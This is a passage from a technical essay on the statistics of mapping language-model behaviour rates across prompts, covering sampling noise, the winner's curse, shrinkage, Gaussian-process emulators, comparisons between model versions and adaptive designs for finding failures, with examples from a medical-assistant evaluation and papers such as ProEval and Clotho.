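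The preference test also shows why such a count can be useful. The two models, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1-nano, each won about half the comparisons, so they looked interchangeable on average. But gpt-4o-mini had a win rate above 0.75 on 23 prompts, and gpt-4.1-nano did on about 20 others.

Adaptive repeats complicate comparisons between systems. If the method chooses prompts separately for each system, the two systems get different numbers of runs on different prompts, which may account for part of the measured difference between them. Kher and colleagues instead choose one prompt at a time for both systems, using the combined expected reduction. In a simulation with only one run for every two prompts per system, this approach identified the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% for equal allocation.

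The method treats prompts as independent, so running the chest-pain prompt gives no information about the left-arm prompt, and the method can't predict the rate for a prompt outside the list. Kher and colleagues mention using a Gaussian process over embeddings to connect prompts, but they leave it out because it adds assumptions and complexity. The medical evaluator could still use their method for a short list of critical messages, such as likely descriptions of a heart attack or stroke, and use the remaining runs to try new wordings and locations for the map.

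## How does sampling noise distort the map?

Even a well-divided budget leaves some sampling noise in the results. People use maps to find extremes, such as the region with the most failures or the place where two versions of a system differ most. The results that look most extreme tend to be ones that noise has exaggerated.

### False peaks

Suppose an evaluator tests 100 prompts, each with a true failure rate of 0.1, and runs every prompt ten times. The chance that a given prompt fails three or more times is

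$$1 - 0.9^{10} - 10(0.1)(0.9^9) - 45(0.1^2)(0.9^8) = 0.07$$

About seven prompts will therefore have observed rates of 0.3 or more, although the system behaves identically on all 100. The highest observed rate will average 0.39, nearly four times the true rate. Adjacent false peaks can look like a region with a high rate. On a 10 by 10 grid, 180 pairs of cells share a side, and the expected number of pairs in which both cells are false peaks is 0.9.

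The observed rate for a prompt chosen in advance is correct on average, but the highest of 100 observed rates is too high on average, because a prompt is more likely to rank first if noise has raised its result. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. The bias shrinks slowly as runs are added. With 40 runs of each prompt, the highest observed rate would still average 0.23.

The same bias affects rankings of models. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) simulated a leaderboard based on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, so that they knew each model's true score. The top score was 1.41 percentage points too high on average. To correct it, they repeatedly drew smaller samples of the tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how much higher the winner scored on the sample than on the full set. Subtracting this excess, rescaled to the full number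 of tasks, reduced the average error to 0.21 points. The noise in their study comes from the choice of tasks rather than from repeated runs, as in the map example, but selection inflates the winner's score in the same way.

An evaluator can correct the estimate for a peak by running the prompt again and using only the new runs. Ten new runs of each of the seven false peaks would give an average rate of 0.1, and probably no more than one of the prompts would reach 0.3 again. Combining the new runs with the old ones would leave some of the bias. A prompt that failed 3 of its first ten runs would have an average combined rate of 0.2, double its true rate.

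If there is no budget for new runs, the evaluator can use five of each prompt's ten runs to find the peak and the other five to measure it. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to cases where developers try many prompts on a benchmark and report the best score. The method fixes a shortlist of prompts, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them. In the experiments, reporting the winning prompt's own score could overstate its performance and change the conclusion about whether the tuned prompt beat the default.

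Rerunning the same prompt removes only the bias from sampling noise. The top prompt's wording is probably also unfavourable, so the evaluator needs to test new prompts with the same coordinates to find out whether the whole region is dangerous.

### Shrinkage and uneven numbers of runs

Shrinkage, which moves noisy estimates towards the overall average, also reduces false peaks. In the example, the observed rates have a variance of about 0.009, which is what sampling noise alone would produce. A hierarchical model would therefore estimate almost no real variation between prompts and move all 100 estimates close to 0.1.

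Shrinkage works better on average than in each case. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that repeatedly propose changes and decide which to keep from their scores on a set of test questions. With the smallest question sets, the systems' reported gains were 10.8 points too high on average, and shrinkage reduced this bias to 0.7 points. But in individual experimental settings with 16 questions and a greedy rule for accepting changes, the remaining bias ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points.

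Shrinkage can also hide real peaks at prompts that have fewer runs than others. Gelman and Price (1999) showed this in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, using cancer rates for US counties, simulated so that the true rates had no geographical pattern. The average county had 80,000 people. The tenth of counties with the highest observed rates had an expected average population of only 16,000, because small counties have noisier rates. For the tenth with the highest shrunken rates, the figure was 190,000, because shrinkage had moved the small counties' rates so far towards the average that few ranked among the highest.

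The equivalent of a county's population on a behaviour map is the number of runs. Suppose failure rates vary between prompts around an average of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and describe them with a Beta(3, 12) distribution:

| Result | Observed rate | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 failures in 5 runs | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 5 failures in 5 runs | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 30 failures in 50 runs | 0.60 | 0.51 |

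Even a prompt that failed all five of its runs would not stand out on a map that highlights shrunken estimates above 0.4. A thinly tested region will look average and uniform whatever its true rates are. An emulator has the same effect where prompts are sparse, because its predictions return to the prior mean there.

Gelman and Price suggest drawing several possible maps from the fitted model instead of one map of best estimates. Each map shows one value drawn at random from each prompt's distribution. The prompt with 3 failures in 5 runs would exceed 0.4 on about one map in six, and the prompt with 30 in 50 would exceed it on nearly all. The evaluator then looks for patterns that appear on most of the maps. If the model is correct, the chance that a prompt is highlighted no longer depends on how many runs it had. Gelman and Price accept that several maps would confuse most audiences, and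 say they know of no satisfactory way to draw one map for general use.

### Failures that the map misses

A prompt with a true failure rate of 0.05 has about a 60% chance of showing no failures in ten runs. A map that marks every prompt without an observed failure as safe will usually mark this one safe, even though the system would fail on it about 5,000 times in 100,000 uses.

To rule out a failure rate of $p$ or higher with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs enough runs without a failure that

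$$(1-p)^r \le 0.05$$

This works out at roughly $3/p$ runs:

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Ten clean runs rule out only rates above 26%. With a budget of 400 runs, the evaluator could rule out a rate of 5% for six prompts, or a rate of 1% for one.

More runs do not fix a rule that calls a prompt unsafe as soon as it fails once. They change which prompts it gets wrong:

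| True failure rate | Marked unsafe after 10 runs | Marked unsafe after 59 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 40% | 95% |
| 0.10 | 65% | 99.8% |

If the evaluator considers a rate of 0.01 acceptable, the longer test finds nearly all the unacceptable prompts but also rejects almost half of the acceptable ones. A better map would show the probability that each prompt's rate exceeds the limit. With a uniform prior, ten clean runs leave a 57% probability that the true rate is above 0.05, so the map should mark the prompt as undecided.

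Pooling the runs from a region reduces the number needed. If the evaluator draws 59 prompts at random from the region, runs each once and sees no failures, the region's average failure rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. But with an average just below 5%, nearly one prompt in twenty could still fail every time.

Pooling runs by category can also leave too few in each to reveal uncommon failures. Broadwater's shallow safety test had only about 15 runs in each risk category. If every prompt in a category fails 5% of the time, there is a 46% chance that 15 independent runs will show no failures. His deeper test found failures in many more categories, though other differences between the two tests may explain part of the increase.

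### Maps that change when repeated

If an evaluator makes the same map twice, using the same prompts but new runs, the two sets of observed rates share the real differences between prompts but have independent sampling noise. Their expected correlation is therefore approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_S^2/r}$$

With the earlier values of 0.04 for the variance between prompts, $\sigma_B^2$, and 0.16 for the sampling variance, $\sigma_S^2$:

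| Runs per prompt | Correlation between the two maps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.8 |

A correlation of 0.9 between the two maps would need 36 runs per prompt, which would limit a budget of 400 runs to 11 prompts. Even at a correlation of 0.8, the list of worst prompts is fairly unstable. If the observed rates are roughly normally distributed, only five or six of the ten worst prompts out of 100 on one map will also be among the ten worst on the other.

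The evaluator can estimate the correlation between two complete maps without making a second one, by splitting each prompt's runs into two halves and correlating the results. If the correlation between halves is $c$, the correlation between complete maps should be about $2c/(1+c)$. With 16 runs per prompt, the expected correlation between halves is 0.67, which gives an estimate of 0.8 for complete maps.

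A high correlation for the whole map does not guarantee reliable detail within a region, because the correlation may come mainly from the difference between paper cuts and emergencies. If the true rates within one region have a variance of only 0.005 and the sampling variance is still 0.16, the correlation within that region is 0.33 after 16 runs per prompt.

Repeating the same texts also makes the map look more stable than it is. In the medical example, the variance is 0.067 for the surface, 0.006 for wording and 0.177 for sampling. With ten runs per prompt, the expected correlation between two maps is 0.80 if the second reuses the same texts and 0.74 if it uses new texts at the same coordinates. With unlimited runs, these correlations would rise to 1 and 0.92.

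Smoothing also raises the correlation, because an emulator averages out some of the noise. But heavy smoothing can make a map very repeatable by removing real peaks.

### Noise or a narrow peak?

An emulator has to decide which differences between neighbouring prompts are real. Suppose the evaluator tests 11 prompts at severities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The true failure rate is 0.7 at a severity of 0.6, and 0.1 everywhere else. Ten runs of each prompt give these observed rates, in order of severity:

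0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.1

The 0.7 is a real peak and the 0.3 is a false one. Now suppose the evaluator gives the emulator only these 11 rates, without the number of runs behind them. The rates have a mean of 0.173 and a variance of 0.035, which a Gaussian process with that mean can explain in two opposite ways:

- **All structure.** The surface has a variance of 0.035 and a length-scale of 0.02, and there is no noise. The length-scale is so short that neighbouring prompts are practically uncorrelated. The fitted surface passes through every observed rate.
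- **All noise.** The surface is flat and the observations have a noise variance of 0.035. The fitted rate is 0.173 everywhere.

Both explanations model the 11 rates as independent draws from the same normal distribution, so maximum likelihood can't distinguish between them. The first explanation includes the false peak in the map, and the second removes the real one.

The number of runs breaks the tie. From the counts, the variance correction described earlier attributes about 0.012 of the total variance to sampling noise. If the evaluator fixes the noise at that value and keeps the short length-scale, each estimate retains about 65% of its difference from the mean:

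| Severity | True rate | Observed | All structure | All noise | Noise estimated from replicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The third fit is far from perfect, but it keeps the real peak and shrinks the false one. A binomial likelihood would also reject the all-noise explanation, because a prompt with a failure rate of 0.173 would fail seven or more times in only about one in 3,000 sets of ten runs. The likelihood could not reject that explanation if every prompt had just one yes/no run.

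Real fits are usually less extreme, but the ambiguity is common. Williams's *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes* shows that the likelihood can have several peaks, each corresponding to a different interpretation of the data. Software that climbs to the nearest peak may report only one interpretation, so the evaluator should start the fit from several length-scales and noise levels. If the resulting maps differ but their likelihoods are similar, the data don't support choosing one map over another.

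### Assuming the same noise everywhere

An emulator that assumes constant noise also misstates its uncertainty. Take four prompts from the medical example, with ten runs each. Their average sampling variance per run is 0.143, so a constant-noise model gives each observed rate a standard error of 0.12 and a 95% interval of about ±0.23. If the emulator uses no information from neighbouring prompts, the results are:

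| True rate of recommending a doctor | True standard error | Assumed standard error | How often the 95% interval contains the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 99.9% |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 98% |
| 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 93% |
| 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 89% |

The average coverage is almost exactly 95%, so checking the map as a whole would reveal no problem. But the intervals are too narrow for reluctant emergency patients, and so wide for willing ones that they can't rule out a failure rate of 20%.

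Assuming constant noise can also lead to a worse choice of prompts. *Replication or exploration?* reports that using this assumption while choosing runs can make the final predictions less accurate, even if the evaluator later fits a model that lets the noise vary across prompts.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose a developer updates the medical assistant and the evaluator makes a second map. Even if the assistant's behaviour hasn't changed, the maps will differ, because each has its own sampling noise. If a prompt has a true failure rate of 0.2 in both versions, and the evaluator marks it unsafe after three or more failures in ten runs, the two maps will disagree about that prompt 44% of the time.

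Subtracting one map from the other adds their noise together. If the true changes have a standard deviation of 0.10, the sampling variance is 0.16 and each version has ten runs per prompt, the observed changes will have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.10^2 + 2 \times 0.16/10} = 0.20$$

Typical changes will look twice as large as they are, and the largest will usually be exaggerated most. If 40 prompts each produce the behaviour half the time in both versions, and each is sampled ten times per version, there is an 82% chance that at least one will show a difference of five or more.

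Unequal numbers of runs can create another false difference. With the Beta(3, 12) distribution from earlier, 3 failures in 5 runs of the old version give a shrunken estimate of 0.30, while 30 failures in 50 runs of the new version give 0.51. The assistant seems to have got worse, although the observed failure rate is 0.60 for both versions. An evaluator should run both versions the same number of times and fit both maps with the same settings.

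Using the same prompts for both versions removes much of the remaining noise because, as noted earlier, differences between prompts largely cancel in the subtraction. Here are the standard errors for the average difference over 40 prompts, with a variance between prompts of 0.04, a sampling variance of 0.16 and a correlation of 0.9 between the versions' true rates:

| | 10 runs per prompt | 100 runs per prompt |
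|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each version | 0.053 | 0.046 |
| The same prompts for both | 0.032 | 0.017 |

Extra runs help much more when the versions share prompts, because the differences between prompts no longer dominate the error. Wang reports a similar pattern for HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions. For a typical pair of models, the smallest statistically significant difference was 11 percentage points without pairing or averaging over repeated answers. Either method alone reduced it to 8 points, and both together reduced it to between 2 and 4.

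The evaluator also has to allow for the number of prompts compared. If two identical versions are compared on 40 prompts, each with its own 95% interval for the difference, there is an 87% chance that at least one interval will wrongly exclude zero. *Joint* intervals are wide enough that, 95% of the time, none of them wrongly excludes zero. For 40 independent comparisons, this means widening each interval from ±1.96 to about ±3.23 standard errors.

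Estimates at neighbouring points on an emulator's map are correlated, so treating them as independent would make the intervals wider than necessary. Prakash, Tuo and Ding (2020), in *Gaussian process aided function comparison using noisy scattered data*, developed a joint band for a whole surface. They wanted to compare wind turbines' power output in different weather, and to find the conditions in which it differed. For two versions of an assistant, the method would work as follows:

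1. Fit a Gaussian process to each version's results and subtract one surface from the other.
2. Calculate how this difference would vary if both sets of results came from the same surface.
3. Simulate many such differences, discard the most extreme 5%, and draw a band around the rest.
4. Mark the regions where the observed difference falls outside the band.

The two sets of results don't need to share inputs or contain replicates. But the basic method assumes that the noise is normally distributed with the same variance everywhere, which isn't true of yes/no scores. It also assumes that the noise in the two sets is independent. If the versions are tested on the same prompts, the method wouldn't account for wording effects cancelling out, and the band would probably be too wide. In that case, the evaluator could instead fit a single emulator to the differences and build the band from that.

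With a joint band, the evaluator can search the whole map for changes. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a comparison chosen before seeing the results, such as whether the update changed the advice given to reluctant emergency patients. If the evaluator picks out the region with the largest change and calculates an ordinary interval for it from the same runs, the winner's curse applies again, and fresh runs are needed to estimate the change in that region.

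## Can earlier results choose the next prompts?

Halfway through a budget of 400 runs, the evaluator may already know that the medical assistant nearly always sends willing emergency patients to a doctor but often fails to send reluctant ones. A design fixed in advance would give the two groups equal shares of the remaining 200 runs anyway. An *adaptive design* instead uses the results so far to decide which prompts come next, in a loop:

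1. Fit the emulator to all the results so far.
2. Score every candidate prompt by how useful its next result should be.
3. Run the candidate with the highest score, or a batch of high scorers.
4. Add the new results and start again, until the budget runs out.

### A scoring rule for each aim

The right score depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Let $c(x,x')$ be the covariance between the surface's values at points $x$ and $x'$, given the results so far, and let $v$ be the variance of one new result around the surface. A new result at $x$ lowers the emulator's variance at $x'$ by $c(x',x)^2/(c(x,x)+v)$.

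To lower the average uncertainty over a map of $M$ points, the evaluator averages this reduction over all of them:

$$A_{\text{map}}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{c(x_j,x)^2}{c(x,x)+v}$$

This is the reduction in integrated error that Binois and colleagues use to choose between repeats and new inputs. To lower the uncertainty about the overall average, the evaluator averages the covariances before squaring:

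$$A_{\text{avg}}(x) = \frac{1}{c(x,x)+v}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}c(x_j,x)\right)^2$$

The order matters when some covariances are negative. Suppose one candidate has a covariance of +0.05 with half the prompts and −0.05 with the other half, perhaps because assistants that are strict with reluctant users tend to be lax with willing ones. Another has a covariance of +0.03 with every prompt. If $c(x,x)+v$ is 0.25 for both, the first scores 0.010 for the map and the second scores 0.0036. For the average, the first scores zero because its positive and negative covariances cancel out, while the second still scores 0.0036.

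When the kernel and the noise are fixed, the emulator's variance doesn't depend on the observed results, so the evaluator can use either formula to plan the whole sequence of prompts before the first run. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProEval* that batches can therefore run in parallel. Earlier results affect these two scores only when the evaluator uses them to re-estimate the length-scale or the noise.

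Results matter directly when the aim is to find where the rate crosses a threshold $T$. A simple score divides the emulator's standard deviation by the distance between its prediction and the threshold:

$$A_{\text{boundary}}(x) = \frac{s(x)}{|\mu(x)-T|}$$

The score is high where the evaluator can't yet tell which side of the threshold a prompt is on. Someone who wants to collect failures needs a different rule. Huang and colleagues keep only candidates with $\mu(x)+\beta s(x) \ge T$ and run the one with the largest variance. A larger $\beta$ admits candidates with lower predicted rates if those predictions are uncertain enough.

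Here are four constructed candidates, all with serious symptoms. The rate is now the rate of failing to recommend a doctor, and the threshold is 0.3:

| Candidate | Predicted failure rate | Standard deviation | Boundary score | Which rule picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild reluctance | 0.28 | 0.04 | 2.0 | Boundary |
| Strong reluctance | 0.45 | 0.15 | 1.0 | Failure search, $\beta=0$ |
| Message in heavy slang | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.25 | Failure search, $\beta=1$ |
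| Flat refusal | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.2 | Highest predicted rate |

The slang message probably causes no problem, but nobody has tested anything like it, so a rule that gives weight to uncertainty picks it. A rule that considers only the highest predicted failure rate would keep choosing flat refusals, whose failure rate the evaluator already knows quite well.

### ProEval

Huang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested the rules for averages and failures on language models. Their emulator started with a rough estimate of which questions are hard, based on the results of earlier models. A score of 1 means a failure and 0 means a success.

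If earlier models have answered the same benchmark, their results provide the coordinates. Suppose five earlier models answered three questions, A, B and C. Models 1 and 2 failed only A and B, and models 3, 4 and 5 failed only C. The failure rates are therefore 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The covariance across models is 0.3 between A and B and −0.3 between A and C. If the noise variance is 0.1 and a new model fails A, the emulator raises its predicted failure rate for B from 0.4 to 0.85 and lowers its prediction for C from 0.6 to 0.15.

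For a new benchmark, ProEval uses text embeddings instead, either raw or adjusted by a small neural network that was trained on past results. To estimate the average, it uses *Bayesian quadrature*, which means averaging the emulator's predictions over all questions instead of averaging the observed scores:

$$\hat S = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}\mu(x_j), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(S) = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{j,k}c(x_j,x_k)$$

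The experiments covered 16 models and nine benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, law and safety. Each benchmark had between 700 and 2,000 questions, and the main comparison allowed 1% of them, or 7 to 20. The baselines were random sampling and four active-testing methods, which use a simpler model to pick questions and then weight the results. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reported errors average out as follows over the nine benchmarks:

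| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 6.7 |
| Four active-testing baselines | 7.1 to 8.1 |
| Past scores, questions chosen at random | 2.7 |
| Past scores, questions chosen by the rule | 1.5 |
| Tuned embeddings, chosen at random | 5.6 |
| Tuned embeddings, chosen by the rule | 7.3 |
| Raw embeddings, chosen at random | 9.2 |
| Raw embeddings, chosen by the rule | 10.6 |

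Most of the gain comes from the earlier models' scores, and choosing the questions adds a smaller improvement. With embeddings, however, choosing the questions increased the average error, probably because the rule relies on the emulator's covariances, which were poor with embeddings. When neither the benchmark nor the model had past results, raw embeddings beat random sampling on six of the nine benchmarks, but large errors on the other three made their average error slightly higher than random sampling's.

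In its main result, ProEval needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than the baselines to estimate the average within one percentage point for Gemini 2.5 Flash on four of the benchmarks. The version with past scores often needed only one or two questions, which is possible only if the earlier models' average was already close to the answer. Each count is the smallest sample at which the error was within one point, and an evaluator who doesn't know the true average can't tell when that happens. With a failure rate of 0.1, a random sample needs 900 questions before its standard error is one point.

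To find failures, the rule chose questions from a fixed pool. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 48% of the chosen questions from StrategyQA, a test of implicit reasoning, compared with 17% of a random selection. On grade-school mathematics, it failed 30% of the chosen questions and 7% of the random ones. In other versions, Gemini 3 Pro wrote new questions modelled on the likely failures, sometimes on a different topic. GPT-5 failed 18.9% of the reasoning questions from one of these versions, compared with 5.1% of questions written without guidance. The target model in the main test ran at temperature 0, so these are counts of failing questions rather than estimates of behaviour rates.

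### What ProEval depends on

The earlier models have to resemble the new one. Huang and colleagues group models by their scores on other benchmarks, use only those in the new model's group, and abstain if the group has fewer than three. Badly chosen source models could increase the error up to 100-fold. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell outside the main group in one such analysis, and estimates of its performance that used past scores were worse than those from random sampling on four of seven benchmarks.

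Three models are very few for this purpose. Even with five, if two models fail each of two unrelated questions, there is a one in ten chance that the same two failed both, and the emulator would then treat the questions as closely linked. With $N$ past models, the covariances also allow predictions to vary in at most $N-1$ independent ways. If every earlier model passed a question, its covariance with all the others is zero, so the emulator predicts a pass with no uncertainty, whatever else the new model gets wrong. A safety evaluator would want to find a failure that is unique to the new model, but this version would miss it. The reported failure searches used embeddings, which avoid this particular problem.

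ProEval also treats yes/no scores as if they had normally distributed noise with the same variance everywhere. This keeps the formulas exact, but the variance of a yes/no score depends on how often the score is yes. Huang and colleagues tried an emulator designed for yes/no data and found that it often did worse, though they say firm conclusions will require more work.

Their theorem limits how far the estimate can be from the one that a correct prior would give. They note that the limit is informative only if the number of past models grows faster than the number of test questions, which might happen when a developer tests many saved versions of one model. But in practice, for 1,319 questions, 13 of them tested, a combined variance of 0.25 and 95% confidence, it would take about 1.6 million past models to bring the limit below 1, the full width of the scale. The theorem also assumes far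 more past models than tested questions, and the experiments used at most 15 past models, and the case for ProEval therefore rests on its measured errors.

### Searching over decoding settings

Long (2025), in *Embracing Ambiguity*, proposes a pipeline for mapping harmful output over decoding settings, such as temperature, as well as prompts:

1. Spread the first settings with a Sobol sequence, and draw about five outputs for each combination of setting and prompt.
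2. Train a neural network that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for untried combinations.
3. Score new settings with a version of the boundary rule, averaged over a sample of prompts, and run the best ones.
4. Fit a *mixture model* to all the results for the final report.

Harm scores may have several modes, or peaks, which an average hides. The mixture model accounts for this by giving each type of output its own distribution and letting the share of each type change with the settings and the prompt. The neural network predicts only one mode, so Long considers it suitable for exploration but not for a final audit.

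In a synthetic test with two settings and three known types of harm, active sampling needed 40% fewer evaluations than a uniform design. In a test on a real model, identified only as "e.g., Llama-2", with three decoding settings and ten outputs per prompt, a sequential design reached the same uncertainty with 30% fewer calls. But that design chose settings by Thompson sampling rather than by the boundary rule, so its result doesn't test that rule. Both savings are hard to assess because the paper gives no result tables or prompt counts.

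### Predicting which inputs will fail

Some methods use signals from inside a model to decide which inputs to focus on. *Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that is meant to reduce the number of answers an expert has to label. It first runs the model on every question, so it doesn't reduce the number of runs.

For each multiple-choice question, they find the model's second most probable answer, and GPT-4o turns it into a statement. The model under test then judges the statement true or false, and its probabilities for the two verdicts determine the question's chance of selection. This puts questions with different answer options on a common scale. The best rule scores a question by

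$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\log P(\text{true}) + \log P(\text{false})\big)$$

The paper describes this as giving less weight to questions on which the model is deceptively confident. But the formula gives 0.69 when the verdicts are equally likely and 1.20 when they are split 90 to 10, so using it directly would give more weight to questions on which the model is confident. The paper doesn't make clear whether those questions received more weight or less.

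With Llama 3.1 8B on two medical question sets and one science set, this rule reduced the squared estimation error by about 40% compared with random sampling, so the typical error fell by about 22%. Selecting questions only because the model was uncertain about them gave nearly twice the squared error of random sampling overall. Relying on a model's stated confidence is therefore risky unless the evaluator has checked it.

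*Clotho* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) predicts failures before the model produces any output. It uses a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that the network computes while processing the input, taken about two-thirds of the way through its layers. Clotho reduces this list to a few dimensions and fits several overlapping normal distributions to the inputs that the model handles correctly. It predicts that the model is likely to fail on an input far from all of these distributions.

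Clotho chooses ten inputs at a time to label. Five could belong to more than one of the distributions, and the other five are as far as possible from everything already labelled. An input passes if more than five of its ten runs are correct.

The tests covered eight tasks, such as fixing typos and finding errors in code, on three small open models. With 500 inputs labelled, an average of 5.4% of the pool, the score ranked a random failing input as riskier than a random passing one 71.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Its correlation with the actual pass rates ranged from 0.14 to 0.70 across tasks and models.

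The scores also transferred to closed models, whose hidden states are not available. Starting with the inputs that looked risky for an open model found an average of 42.5 failures per 100 inputs in Claude Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, compared with 18.7 for random order. But transferred scores sometimes did worse than random order. On a task of repairing broken data files, testing in the order given by Mistral's scores found about 8 failures by GPT-4o mini in 500 inputs, compared with about 15 for random order.

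Clotho produces a ranking rather than a behaviour rate, so it can't replace an emulator. Its score might work as an extra coordinate or as a way to choose candidates from a large pool. It is hard to use with a small budget, because 500 labelled inputs with ten runs each take 5,000 runs. The medical evaluator has enough runs for 40 such inputs.

### Failure boundaries in engineering

Engineers have a similar problem when they simulate which combinations of load and material strength make a beam fail, because each run may take hours. A widely used method called AK-MCS fits a Gaussian process and runs the input with the smallest value of $|\mu(x)-T|/s(x)$, the reciprocal of the boundary score. It stops when this ratio is at least 2 for every candidate, which means that no candidate has more than about a 2.3% probability of being on the wrong side of the boundary.

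This works well partly because most such simulators have no sampling noise. One run settles which side an input is on, so the search moves elsewhere. A language model's behaviour rate may need many runs, and the number grows quickly near the threshold. For a threshold of 0.5, these are the runs needed to put one prompt's rate two standard errors away from it:

| True rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|
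| 0.30 | 21 |
| 0.40 | 96 |
| 0.45 | 396 |
| 0.48 | 2,496 |

A search that keeps running each prompt until it is clear which side of the boundary its rate falls on could use the medical evaluator's entire budget on a single prompt with a rate of 0.45. It is more sensible to cap the runs at each point and mark a band around the boundary as undecided. Differences in wording also blur the boundary, because two prompts with the same severity and reluctance may have rates on opposite sides of it.

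The score should include only uncertainty about the surface, as it does in the engineering method. For yes/no scores, Long's version adds the variance of a single run, which doesn't shrink as the evaluator does more runs. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and 2,500 runs at one setting have put the rate at 0.48 with a standard error of 0.01, while an almost untested setting has a predicted rate of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Long's score is about 25 for the first setting and 2.7 for the second, so the search would return to the first. Using only the surface's uncertainty, the scores are 0.5 and 1.5, so the search would move to the second.

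A single failing prompt may just have an unlucky wording. Nguyen and Nguyen, in *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*, therefore look for groups of failures in systems that classify images or text. They define a failure pattern as a connected group of similar misclassified examples, with a minimum size set by the user. They choose each batch with a determinantal point process, which favours examples that have a high predicted chance of failure and differ from each other. Choosing only the highest-scoring candidates would often fill the batch with near-copies.

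### Biased averages

An adaptive design picks unusual prompts, so the plain average of its results can be a badly wrong estimate of the failure rate across the whole pool. Suppose a pool has 1,000 prompts, and the failure rate is 0.5 for 100 of them and 0.02 for the rest. The true average is 0.068, but if the design gives half its runs to those 100 prompts, the observed average will be about 0.26.

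The bias can also go the other way. Suppose every prompt has a failure rate of 0.1, and the evaluator runs each one twice, adding eight more runs only if at least one of the first two fails. About 81% of the prompts stop after two runs with an observed failure rate of zero. The average of the observed rates is then about 0.035, roughly a third of the true value. Dividing all failures by all runs gives the correct 0.1, but only because every prompt has the same failure rate. If the rates differed, this calculation would give too much weight to the prompts that fail more often.

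Weighting by the chance of selection corrects the first kind of bias. If each of $m$ runs draws prompt $i$ from a pool of $n$ with probability $q_i$, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\frac{y_i}{n\,q_i}$$

In the pool of 1,000, results from the risky group get a weight of 0.2 and the others 1.8, which brings the expected average back to 0.068. When prompts are sampled without replacement, a scheme called LURE adjusts the weights as the pool shrinks. Either way, every prompt needs some chance of selection. A rule that always runs the highest-scoring candidate gives the others none, so weighting can't correct the resulting bias.

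Weighting can also make the average unstable when some prompts have a small chance of selection. If the safe group got only 5% of 400 runs, each of its results would have a weight of 18, and one failure would add 0.045 to an average whose true value is 0.068. Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues had this problem with a method that first picked a cluster of questions and then a question within it. On two of their three datasets, the weighted estimate had a larger error than the unweighted, biased average.

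The alternative is to average the emulator's predictions, as Huang and colleagues do. Choosing prompts from earlier results doesn't bias these predictions if the emulator's assumptions are right. But the risk of error then comes from the assumptions rather than the sampling, and the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo show what can happen when the assumptions fail.

### When the early fit is wrong

Misleading early results can keep a search away from the failures it is meant to find. If a risky prompt passes its first ten runs, an emulator without a binomial likelihood may treat its failure rate as known to be exactly zero. The failure-search condition $\mu+\beta s \ge T$ then cannot be met for any value of $\beta$, so the search never tests that prompt again.

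In Clotho's experiments, the inputs that Llama handled correctly on a task of adding up odd numbers formed several separate clusters. Choosing only inputs that were ambiguous under the current fit missed the outer clusters, while choosing distant inputs found them. On a spelling task with a single cluster, distant inputs were mostly unhelpful outliers. Across all tasks, Clotho's equal split between ambiguous and distant inputs gave predictions whose correlation with actual pass rates was about 16% higher than with random selection, but only 2.5% higher than with distant inputs alone. Yoon and colleagues chose an equal split because they had no prior knowledge of the space, and did not tune it.

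The simplest protection is to reserve a share of the runs for prompts drawn at random from the whole pool. If a hidden group of prompts fails half the time, the chance that the random runs expose at least one of its failures is:

| Random share of 400 runs | Group is 5% of the pool | Group is 1% of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (40 runs) | 64% | 18% |
| 20% (80 runs) | 87% | 33% |
| 50% (200 runs) | 99% | 63% |

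Choosing prompts at random for 20% of the runs protects well against fairly common blind spots but poorly against rare ones. It also keeps every result's weight at or below 5, because each prompt has at least a fifth of the chance of being chosen that it would have under purely random sampling.

The random runs should continue throughout the study, because an adaptive search tends to finish in one part of the map. If the assistant is updated late in the study and there are no random runs elsewhere, the evaluator could mistake the effect of the update for a feature of that part.

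### A poor map everywhere else

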